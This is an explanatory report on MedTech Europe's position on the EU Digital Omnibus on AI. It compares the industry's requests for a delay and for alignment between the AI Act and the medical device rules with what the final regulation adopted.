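# MedTech Europe's position on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI

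## What rules apply to an AI medical device, and what did the Commission propose to change?

MedTech Europe is the European trade association for makers of medical devices, diagnostics and digital health products. In 2025 and 2026 it lobbied on how the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act), should apply to medical devices that use AI. It was responding to the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), a set of amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 19 November 2025. MedTech Europe asked for more time before the Act's main duties apply to its industry's products, and for an end to the overlap between the Act and the safety rules that devices already have to meet.

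According to MedTech Europe's *About us* page, the association began in October 2012 as an alliance of EDMA, which represented the diagnostics industry, and Eucomed, which represented device makers. Its members include national trade associations, pan-European product associations and large multinational manufacturers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices puts the industry at more than 38,000 companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. The companies employ more than 930,000 people in total.

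### How a device becomes high-risk

Two regulations, called the device rules in this report, governed the safety of these products before the AI Act existed: Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the MDR) on medical devices and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR) on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. Each sorts products into four classes of increasing risk: I, IIa, IIb and III for medical devices, and A to D for in vitro diagnostics.

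A device's risk class determines who carries out the conformity assessment, the check that the device meets its legal requirements before sale. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices do this alone. Most other devices need an independent organisation, called a notified body, to take part before the manufacturer can affix the CE marking.

The AI Act builds on that system. It attaches its main duties to "high-risk AI systems", and a device becomes one under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions:

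- The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or is a safety component of such a product. The MDR and the IVDR are both in Annex I.
- The product needs a conformity assessment by a third party.

A separate route, Article 6(2), covers the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification and the triage of emergency patients.

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national device authorities, published a question-and-answer document jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. It is not legally binding, but it is the most direct official account of how the device rules and the AI Act fit together. MDCG (2025) addressed the device classes as follows.

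| Product | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, unless sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products (no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
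| IVDR class A, sterile, and classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a health institution makes and uses in-house | No | No |

A simple class I app that its maker certifies without a notified body is therefore not high-risk, and neither is a tool that a hospital builds for its own patients. But most clinical AI needs a notified body and is high-risk, because the MDR's classification rules generally put software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Products that are not high-risk must still follow the AI Act's bans on certain practices (Article 5) and, where relevant, its transparency duties (Article 50).

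The device class determines whether the AI system is high-risk under the AI Act, but high-risk status does not raise the device's class. The term "high-risk" can mislead, because a class IIa device, which the Commission describes as low to medium risk, gets the same label as a class III implant.

### The duties, and what the device rules already require

The duties are in Chapter III of the AI Act. Section 2 of that chapter (Articles 8 to 15) sets the requirements for the system itself:

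- risk management over the whole life of the system;
- governance of the data used for training, validation and testing;
- technical documentation;
- automatic recording of events in logs;
- transparency, including instructions for those who use the system;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Section 3 (Articles 16 to 27) places duties on companies and users. The provider, which for a device means the manufacturer, must have a quality management system, keep documents and logs, correct faulty systems and cooperate with authorities. Importers and distributors must make their own checks. A deployer, such as a hospital, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. Article 27 requires only certain deployers of Annex III systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, so it does not apply to a device that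 is high-risk solely under Article 6(1).

Much of this will be familiar to a device manufacturer. The table below draws on the comparison by MDCG.

| Subject | AI Act | MDR and IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | A system with at least thirteen elements, in proportion to the size of the company | A system in proportion to the risk class and type of device |
| Risk management | Continuous, and includes fundamental rights, bias in data and robustness | Continuous, and centred on health and safety |
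| Data | Training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, with checks for bias | Clinical data that are robust, come from well-designed studies and represent the intended use |
| Technical documentation | Adds data governance, test results and the computing resources behind the system | Describes the software, its architecture, its data processing and the management of its risks |

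The same document states that the device rules address the risks of medical software but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". It treats data governance, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight as additions that the manufacturer has to work into its existing quality system.

The AI Act has several provisions to avoid duplicate paperwork under the Act and the device rules. Article 8(2) lets manufacturers include the Act's testing, reporting and documentation in procedures they already follow under the device rules. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) do the same for risk management and quality management, and Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation. Under Article 43(3), manufacturers also go through a single conformity assessment, the one in the device rules, which then covers the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act as well. Manufacturers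 must still provide the additional content the Act requires, and they need a notified body competent to assess it. By December 2025, Member States had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR.

### Section A and Section B of Annex I

All of this applies to devices because the MDR and the IVDR are listed in Section A of Annex I. Section A originally listed twelve product laws, including these two and the laws on toys, lifts and radio equipment. Chapter III applies directly to the products these laws cover, alongside the product law itself. Section B lists other laws, including those on civil aviation, motor vehicles, railways and marine equipment.

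Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the AI Act. Under the wording now in force, only Article 6(1), Article 60a (on testing in real-world conditions) and Articles 102 to 112 apply in full. Articles 57 to 59, which mainly concern regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing new systems), also apply, but only to the extent that the product law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Articles 8 to 27 therefore do not bind the manufacturer of a Section B product, even if its AI is classified as high-risk.

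The requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 are supposed to apply through the Section B laws instead. Articles 102 to 109 amend those laws so that the Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes detailed AI rules under them. These rules take the form of implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law, or delegated acts, which supplement or amend its non-essential parts. In civil aviation, for instance, the Commission has to consider the Act's requirements, such as those on data and human oversight, when it adopts such acts for AI safety components. Until it adopts them, an aircraft manufacturer has no AI Act requirement of that kind to meet. The aviation amendment also covers only the requirements for the system, not the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3.

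### What the Omnibus would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on AI left the device rules in Section A. Its main concern was delay in putting the Act into practice. Member States had been slow to designate authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and there were no harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission estimated that the changes would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million across all sectors. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

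Under the original text, Article 6(1) and its obligations were to apply from 2 August 2027, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). The best-known change would have delayed the high-risk duties until after the Commission had confirmed, by a formal decision, that standards, common specifications or guidelines were available to help companies comply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*, the duties would have applied six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for products under Article 6(1), including medical devices.

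The proposal limited the wait with backstop dates, by which the duties would start whether or not the support was ready. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives these dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. A decision in January 2027 would have started the duties for devices in January 2028. A decision after 2 August 2027 would not have changed the start date for devices, because the backstop date would have come first.

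A notified body that already assesses devices needs a further designation under the AI Act to assess the AI in them. The Commission also proposed that a body seeking both designations could submit one application and go through one assessment, and it named the MDR and the IVDR as examples. This option would exist only where the product law itself provided for such a procedure. Notified bodies already working under Section A laws would have 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act. Under the proposal, a manufacturer whose product falls under both Section A and Annex III would follow the procedure in the product law.

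Article 60 of the AI Act originally let providers test only Annex III systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox before putting them on the market. The proposal extended this to Section A products, which include medical devices. Other laws on testing would still apply, including the MDR's rules on clinical investigations of devices. For Section B products, the Commission suggested voluntary written agreements with interested Member States.

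Finally, the Commission proposed a new Article 4a on sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data, exceptionally, to find and correct bias. Article 4a would extend that permission to deployers, and to other AI systems and models. A hospital could then check whether a diagnostic tool performs worse for one ethnic group, and the maker of a class I app outside the high-risk category could do the same for its app. They could use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, were inadequate for the purpose, and they would have to secure the sensitive data and delete them once the bias is corrected.

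### What the device revision would change

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate regulation to simplify the MDR and the IVDR, COM(2025) 1023 (the device revision). Most of it has little to do with AI. It would end the five-year limit on certificates, widen the kinds of clinical data that manufacturers can use and reduce the work of notified bodies on lower- and medium-risk devices. The Commission estimated the savings at more than €3 billion a year.

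The part on the AI Act moves the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B. The Commission said it wanted to prevent overlapping requirements. After the move, it could use its delegated and implementing powers "where needed" to set AI requirements for devices, taking Chapter III, Section 2 into account. Notified bodies assessing high-risk AI in devices would still have to meet the AI-related requirements in Article 31 of the AI Act.

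The revision would also lower the risk class of some software and remove notified bodies from the assessment of sterile class A diagnostics. Under Article 6(1), a product is high-risk only if it needs third-party assessment, so any product that no longer needs one would also leave that category.

The Omnibus would change the start date and testing rules that apply to medical devices as Section A products, but the proposed revision of the device rules would then remove them from Section A. If legislators adopted that removal, the Omnibus changes would lose most of their purpose for MedTech Europe's members.

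### How the Omnibus became law

The Omnibus moved quickly because the AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, when the Annex III duties were also due to start. Two parliamentary committees shared responsibility for it, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties. The dates up to Parliament's approval come largely from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), Parliament's research department, and the later ones from the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

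| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal, COM(2025) 836 |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council, which represents national governments, adopts its negotiating mandate |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| Late April 2026 | Negotiators fail to reach the agreement expected by then |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a deal |
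| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of both institutions sign the regulation |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |

The April delay arose in the trilogue, the negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes it to disagreement over Annex I. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that, after the May deal, the Council committed by letter on 13 May to approve Parliament's position, a month before Parliament voted on it.

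The regulation replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. It moved only the machinery law from Section A to Section B of Annex I and left the MDR and the IVDR in Section A. Whether medical devices stay there now depends on the device revision, which was still under way in December 2026.

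## How long a delay did MedTech Europe ask for, and what did it get?

MedTech Europe asked for a two-year delay and got one year. Before the Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The association first asked for 2 August 2029, and later for a date two years after a formal declaration that the system was ready. Parliament and Council chose 2 August 2028, and did not make that date conditional on readiness.

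### From a fixed date to a readiness test

MedTech Europe first asked for a delay three months before the Commission published the Omnibus. Its paper *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation* (2025), dated 20 August, called for a start date of 2 August 2029 for AI systems that the device rules already cover. The association wanted the Commission to put the extension in place before the end of 2025. It said the Commission, and in particular its AI Office, should use the extra time to support the work on standards and build capacity in notified bodies and national authorities.

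The Commission's proposal of 19 November instead made the start conditional, with 2 August 2028 as the backstop date. A day later, MedTech Europe's *Europe's health innovation needs true digital simplification* (2025) welcomed the conditional mechanism and repeated the association's request for 2 August 2029. It did not say whether that date should replace the whole mechanism or only the backstop date.

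By March 2026 MedTech Europe had dropped the fixed date from its request. *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), its response to the Commission's consultation, asked for the duties to apply two years after "the system is formally declared ready". Before that declaration, harmonised standards, notified body capacity and all the required guidance would have to be in place. This test was stricter than the Commission's, which did not cover notified bodies.

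The association also wanted the Artificial Intelligence Board and a "Stakeholder Forum" (presumably the advisory forum that the AI Act provides for) to take part formally in the assessment. They should rely on clear evidence that there were enough notified bodies and that the standards were fit for purpose. The response did not specify how many notified bodies would be enough or who would make the final declaration, and it gave no backstop date.

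MedTech Europe wanted two years, and the German medical technology association BVMed similarly asked for an adjustment period of at least 24 months in *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), also published in March.

### What each version would have meant

The table shows when the duties would start for a medical device under each version, depending on when the declaration of readiness came.

| Version | Declared on 1 February 2027 | Declared on 1 February 2028 | Never declared |
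|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| MedTech Europe, August 2025 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2029 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 1 February 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| MedTech Europe, March 2026 | 1 February 2029 | 1 February 2030 | No date |
| Omnibus as adopted | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

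The March request could have led to a shorter or longer delay than the fixed date the association had asked for in 2025. If the declaration had come before 2 August 2027, the duties would have started earlier than that fixed date. Each month the declaration came after 2 August 2027 would have added a month to the delay, with no limit.

### Do the reasons hold up?

The August 2025 paper gave six reasons for the delay. Five concerned standards, guidance, notified bodies and the industry's unfinished move to the device rules. The other, the legal status of devices in clinical studies, has little to do with timing. In March 2026 the association placed more emphasis on missing national authorities.

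MedTech Europe was right that the standards were late. In August 2025 it expected them only in 2026, which it considered too close to the 2027 start date. In July 2026, recital 40 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 still cited the delayed availability of standards, common specifications and guidance as a reason for postponement. Recital 21 says the Commission should request further standardisation documents for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. Those documents are to build on the AI Act standards, so they will come even later.

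Late standards do not make compliance impossible, however, because their use is voluntary. MedTech Europe cited *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper adopted that April by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. Team-NB wrote that the absence of standards "may not be insurmountable", since the legal framework also takes account of the state of the art, but it expected compliance problems and higher costs for both developers and assessors.

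The Commission must now publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the AI Act's risk and quality management duties into manufacturers' existing systems. Guidance on monitoring devices after sale is due by 2 September 2027. If the Commission keeps to these dates, manufacturers will have the guidance about a year before the duties start, half the time MedTech Europe wanted.

The complaint about national authorities was also well founded. Member States had until 2 August 2025 to appoint them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of the appointments, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. MedTech Europe wrote in March 2026 that many Member States had still not appointed a notifying authority, the body that designates notified bodies. Recital 40 gives the delay in establishing authorities as a second reason for postponement.

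### Is there a shortage of notified bodies?

MedTech Europe relied on Team-NB for its claim that notified bodies might run short. Team-NB had warned of a shortage, but it attributed the problem to national law. A notified body cannot seek designation for high-risk AI until its Member State has passed the necessary legislation, and several states were slow to do so. Team-NB was not very worried about the assessment work itself. Its members had been assessing AI in medical devices for years, and it expected "a smooth building of capacities".

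Team-NB's later figures make a general shortage of staff look unlikely. Team-NB (2026) surveyed 41 notified bodies about 2025 and published the results in May 2026:

- Internal staff for conformity assessment fell by 8%, from about 3,630 to 3,360 full-time equivalents. The use of external contractors fell by 21%.
- Applications for AI and machine-learning devices fell by half, while certificates for them rose by 40%. Under the MDR there were 86 applications and 175 certificates, and under the IVDR 19 and 8.
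- About 65% of the MDR files that manufacturers submitted lacked half of the information needed, so some of the delay in certification starts with the manufacturers.

Team-NB concluded that notified bodies had had more than enough resources and "now they have too many". It blamed the decline on manufacturers suspending applications and postponing procedures already under way, and expected it to last until legislators had voted on the device revision. Team-NB has reason to stress the damage, because its members depend on assessment fees and would lose some work under the revision, but lay-offs are hard to reconcile with a staff shortage.

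There may still be a shortage of assessors later. Training one takes 12 to 18 months, according to Team-NB, and some notified bodies may close, so staff who leave in 2026 will not be easy to replace by August 2028. Nobody yet knows how much AI work there will be by then, since that depends partly on how broadly authorities interpret "AI system".

The legal bottleneck is still the stronger argument for delay. After the May 2026 deal, Team-NB estimated that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave notified bodies about a year and a half to get designated and then assess the devices. Team-NB called this challenging, complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused, and predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline. The Omnibus lets existing notified bodies for devices assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after its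 entry into force, but that period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

MedTech Europe's remaining reason was that manufacturers and notified bodies were still busy with the device rules. The survey supports this. By the end of 2025, notified bodies had received 25,978 applications and issued 13,953 certificates under the MDR, and had received 3,076 applications and issued 2,104 certificates under the IVDR. Applications and certificates do not match one to one, but the gap suggests that much work remained. The EU had already extended the deadlines of the device rules four times, which MedTech Europe attributed largely to slow designation of notified bodies.

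### The case against waiting

The most direct criticism came from BSI, a certification group that runs one of the notified bodies for medical devices. BSI (2026) accepted that Member States had difficulties, but it opposed any link between the start of the duties and the availability of standards. It argued that companies do not have to use standards and that nobody can say when the standards will be finished, so tying the duties to them leaves manufacturers, authorities and notified bodies without a date to plan for.

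BSI also argued that users go without the AI Act's safeguards on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights while the duties are on hold. It added that delay is meant to give notified bodies time to build capacity but can discourage them from investing in AI expertise, because they do not know when they will need it. BSI said it was already making such investments, so it stands to lose from a long wait. It supported "hard backstops" instead.

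Team-NB raised a related concern in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), sent in October before the Commission published its proposal. It wrote that frequent changes and extensions leave companies unevenly prepared, which makes assessments more expensive. It too feared a lack of notified bodies, but it asked for designation through existing procedures and compensation for extra costs rather than a later date.

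MedTech Europe had already addressed safety in its August 2025 paper, arguing that the device rules would continue to ensure the safety and performance of AI devices in the meantime. This is partly true, because notified bodies already check these products and a delay to the AI Act does not suspend those checks. But according to official MDCG guidance, the device rules do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, which are the risks BSI had in mind.

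The association was less able to answer objections about planning. In its March 2026 response, it called a predictable framework essential. But a two-year period that starts on an unknown date, with no backstop, is harder to plan for than either the Commission's proposal or the association's earlier request. The 2029 date did not have this problem.

### A date it had called unrealistic

The final text matches BSI's position on this point. Article 113 of the AI Act, as amended, sets 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), including those in medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems. Both dates are the same as the Commission's backstops, and the article does not make them depend on standards, guidance or notified bodies. The readiness idea remains only in recital 40, which says that the Commission should ensure that support measures are in place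 in due time, but the duties start on the set dates even if the Commission is late.

This is still slightly better for manufacturers than the proposal, because the Commission can no longer bring the start date forward by confirming early that support is available.

Article 111(2), which the Omnibus clarified, also gives some relief to devices already on the market. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The start date therefore matters most for new models and redesigned software. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could affect devices sold to public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

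In March 2026 MedTech Europe wrote that neither 2 August 2027 nor 2 August 2028 was a realistic date for its sector. On 4 June, its *reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) described the postponement to 2 August 2028 as reflecting one of the association's "key recommendations". The two statements are compatible only if the recommendation was for a postponement of any length. The association got half of the extension it had asked for in 2025, without any of the conditions it wanted in 2026.

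The June post also makes the delay look like two years, when it was one. It gives the old start date for AI in products as 2 August 2026, but that was the date for Annex III systems. The old date for medical devices was 2 August 2027, as the association's own papers of August 2025 and March 2026 state. Recital 40 of the final regulation contains the same simplification, giving 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties in general.

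### The marking of AI-generated content

MedTech Europe made a separate request about Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial. The article does not explicitly exclude medical devices, so it might cover, for example, software that drafts the text of a radiology report.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Commission had proposed delaying it by six months. MedTech Europe welcomed this, but in March 2026 it asked for the duty to start at the same time as the high-risk duties, which it wanted to begin two years after the declaration of readiness. It noted that guidance and a code of practice were not expected before mid-2026. It argued that without clarification for their sector, manufacturers might change their processes too early or take measures that do little for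 patients.

The legislators instead shortened the extension to four months. It covers only generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, and their providers had to comply by 2 December 2026.

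## Which AI Act provisions did it want matched to the device rules?

MedTech Europe also wanted changes where the AI Act regulates the same matters as the device rules but in different terms. Its August 2025 paper raised substantial modification, clinical studies, risk management and the designation of notified bodies. Its March 2026 response added the term "safety component" and Article 4a, which the Commission had proposed in the meantime.

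| Request | Result in the final law |
|---|---|
| Align "substantial modification" with the tests for changes to devices | No change, but Commission guidelines are to follow |
| Clarify "safety component" | A new definition, with exclusions |
| Exempt devices in clinical studies | No exemption, but a route through the real-world testing rules |
| Accept the industry's risk-management standards | No automatic acceptance, but joint standards and guidelines are to follow |
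| Let notified bodies apply once for both designations | Yes, if the device rules provide for it |
| Loosen three safeguards in Article 4a | No |

### When does a retrained algorithm need a new assessment?

Manufacturers often update software after sale. Both the AI Act and the device rules require them to go back to the notified body if a change is big enough, but the two laws set different tests for what counts as big enough.

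Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

The device rules do not define "significant change", and MedTech Europe pointed to long-standing MDCG guidance as the accepted test. For the highest-risk devices, Section 4.10 of Annex IX to the MDR requires the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The same annex uses the term "substantial changes" for changes to the quality management system or the range of devices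 it covers.

Suppose a company sells class III software that reads brain scans to guide acute stroke treatment, and changes the software a year later. The likely results are as follows.

| Change | AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining under a plan the notified body checked at the start | No new assessment | Probably no new approval |
| Unplanned retraining that alters accuracy | New assessment if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements | Approval needed, perhaps with only a supplement to the certificate |
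| Unplanned retraining that extends the software to children | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes | Approval needed, and probably a new assessment |
| Unplanned change to the event logs alone | Possibly a new assessment, because logging is a high-risk requirement | Probably no approval |

The first row depends on the joint guidance document of June 2025 (MDCG 2025-6 / AIB 2025-1). In it, MDCG explained that a manufacturer can describe future changes in its technical documentation, together with the expected performance and how it will validate each change. If the notified body assesses that plan at the start, the changes are not substantial modifications. In MDCG's view, they are not changes to the certified device under the MDR or the IVDR either.

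This removes much of the conflict for manufacturers that can predict their updates. However, MDCG wrote its answer for systems that continue to learn after sale, and it is less clear how it applies to a company that retrains a model in-house and then releases an update. Article 3(23) would exempt a planned update of that kind, but MDCG did not say how the device rules would treat it. MDCG expected future EU guidance on update plans to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which was still drafting its own guidance.

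In August 2025, MedTech Europe asked the Commission to align the AI Act's definition with the device rules and their guidance. It suggested that revising the joint document could partly achieve this. In March 2026 it added that companies needed guidance early, because they cannot easily reverse decisions on software architecture or training data while they wait for case law.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the final regulation changed Article 3(23) or Article 43(4). MDCG had already called substantial modification an "autonomous concept", meaning that guidance on the device rules does not determine what it covers. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and MDCG expects to assess afterwards how they apply to devices.

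The association was right that manufacturers will have to run two tests for each update. But the device test concerns safety and performance, so under full alignment a notified body might never review a change that weakened only the logs or human oversight arrangements.

The terminology is also more confusing than MedTech Europe suggested. Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts models already on sale when the high-risk duties start, unless their design later undergoes "significant changes". Recital 177 equates that phrase with substantial modification, so "significant change" has a different meaning in the AI Act than in device guidance.

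The joint document also needs updating on this exemption. MDCG had applied it to individual units, but the final regulation applies it to whole models.

### What is a safety component?

MedTech Europe complained in March 2026 that the device rules have no established concept matching "safety component", the term Article 6(1) of the AI Act uses for high-risk AI that is not itself a regulated product. It asked for clarification and alignment with device terminology, which would be difficult if the device rules have no equivalent.

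The original definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. It did not explain "safety function". The Commission's proposal left the definition alone, but Parliament and the Council revised it in the May 2026 deal:

- A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety.
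- Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety.

This probably changes little for medical devices. Diagnostic software sold on its own is itself a device, so its status does not depend on the definition. The definition matters more for AI built into hardware. An algorithm that detects air in an infusion pump's line is a safety component, while one that predicts when the pump needs servicing may not be. An algorithm that cleans up images to speed up a scanner looks like performance optimisation, but if a fault could hide a tumour, Article 6(1b) would bring it back into scope.

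In its June reaction, MedTech Europe listed the new definition among the changes that narrow the high-risk category, but did not claim any particular benefit for devices.

Trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), by contrast, warned in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that any further narrowing could take systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. They were writing about machinery, but the concern also applies to devices. Under Recital 7, the provider determines the intended purpose, so Article 6(1b) is the main protection against a manufacturer that presents a safety function as a convenience.

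### Is a device in a clinical study "on the market"?

Manufacturers often have to test a new device on patients before they can affix the CE marking. The MDR calls such a test a clinical investigation, and the IVDR equivalent is a performance study. Both regulations exclude the devices in these studies from their definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

The AI Act has no such exclusion. It defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, which could cover supplying diagnostic software to a hospital for a trial. On that reading, the manufacturer would need to pass the conformity assessment before running the study that produces the evidence for that assessment.

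In its August 2025 paper, MedTech Europe wanted the devices exempted from the AI Act's obligations, provided that the studies complied with the device rules and respected fundamental rights. In its March 2026 paper, it asked only for a statement that the devices are not "placed on the market" or "put into service" under the Act.

The MDCG had already tried to settle the question in a document that treated clinical investigations and performance studies as real-world testing, which may take place before a product is on the market if the testing complies with the device rules. MedTech Europe pointed out that the document is not binding and does not reflect the Commission's official position.

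MDCG's answer also left a gap, because treating a clinical study as real-world testing removed it from the Article 2(8) exemption without clearly bringing it under Article 60. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before sale from the AI Act, but that exemption expressly excludes real-world testing. Article 60 sets the conditions for real-world testing, but at the time it covered only Annex III systems.

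The Omnibus closed much of this gap by extending Article 60 to Section A products, as the Commission had proposed. Under Article 3(57), real-world testing that meets Article 60's conditions does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, which is close to what MedTech Europe wanted.

The conditions may be a problem, however. A market surveillance authority has to approve a testing plan, and a test can last no more than six months, extendable by another six. Clinical studies can take longer. Article 60 applies without prejudice to the device rules' own provisions on studies, but legislators did not settle whether a company that complies with those provisions must also meet Article 60's conditions. MedTech Europe had warned about this kind of double application in March.

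### Can ISO 14971 cover the AI Act's risks?

Device manufacturers generally manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard. Both the standard and the AI Act define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 14971 counts injury and damage to health, property or the environment as harm, while Article 9 of the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

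Software that evaluates blood tests might flag patients of one ethnic group for a repeat sample more often than other patients. Under ISO 14971, an extra blood sample is a minor harm that the manufacturer may be able to justify by the benefit of the test. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer also has to consider whether the difference amounts to discrimination, which is hard to weigh against a clinical benefit.

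MedTech Europe feared that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, would write cross-sector AI standards that conflict with the standards its members already use. In August 2025 it wanted the Commission to confirm that complying with sector standards can fulfil the AI Act's obligations. It also preferred international standards to EU-only ones, because its members sell worldwide. By March 2026 it wanted sector standards to be recognised only for "corresponding" obligations and "where appropriate".

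The later request is easier to defend. ISO 14971 can plausibly cover much of the health and safety part of Article 9, but it was not designed to address fundamental rights.

Under its own proposal, the Commission would have had to take AI Act obligations into account when adopting detailed measures under certain other EU laws. MedTech Europe found this too vague to prevent conflicts. The final regulation goes further by requiring the Commission to request joint standards and publish guidelines. However, recital 37 contradicts the association's premise by stating that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them".

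A new Article 2(13) could do more, because it requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which AI Act duties may be limited where a Section A law already gives equivalent or better protection. These duties can include risk management. The equivalent protection must come from the requirements of the device rules themselves, so following ISO 14971 would not be enough to qualify.

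### One application for notified bodies

In August 2025 MedTech Europe reported that few notified bodies for devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act. It also reported that regulators disagreed on whether these bodies needed full designation or only specific technology codes, which define what a notified body is competent to assess. The association asked the Commission to let notified bodies use their existing MDR and IVDR codes.

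In March 2026 MedTech Europe supported the single application the Commission had proposed. It doubted this would be enough, because notified bodies would still have to recruit scarce AI specialists, and argued that only a move to Section B would fully solve the problem.

Article 28(8) of the final text keeps the single application, and a body designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. But the article also keeps the condition that the product law must provide for the procedure, and neither the MDR nor the IVDR currently does. Notified bodies for devices therefore cannot use the single application until legislators amend the device rules.

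Legislators did not adopt the request on codes either. Annex XIV creates AIP 0111 for AI under the MDR, AIP 0112 for AI under the IVDR, and a separate series for types of technology. To assess the stroke software, a notified body would presumably need AIP 0111 and AIH 0204, the code for machine learning that processes images and video. If the company added a generative model to draft the radiologist's report, the notified body would probably need AIH 0301 too. The product codes refer back to the device rules, but the technology codes describe an additional competence that notified bodies have to prove.

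### Sensitive data and bias

MedTech Europe strongly supported Article 4a, which lets companies and users process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. But it objected to three of the article's six safeguards because it thought they went beyond the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data.

| Safeguard in Article 4a(1) | MedTech Europe's objection |
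|---|---|
| (b) State-of-the-art security and privacy measures | The GDPR adjusts security to the risk and context |
| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Companies should be able to use contractors that process data for them under the GDPR |
| (f) Records that explain why the processing was strictly necessary | GDPR records are a factual inventory, and impact assessments already cover necessity |

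The objection to point (d) is the most serious in practice. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes a contractor that processes data on a company's behalf, but Article 4a refers to "other parties", which is not a defined term. A manufacturer that stores patient data with a cloud provider therefore cannot be sure it complies. The objection to point (b) is weaker, because the GDPR also lists the state of the art among the factors for choosing a level of security. Point (f) duplicates some work, but a company that has already done an impact assessment should have the required reasons at hand.

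The three safeguards were already in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, as recital 9 confirms. MedTech Europe was therefore asking legislators to loosen existing protections while extending the permission to more companies and users.

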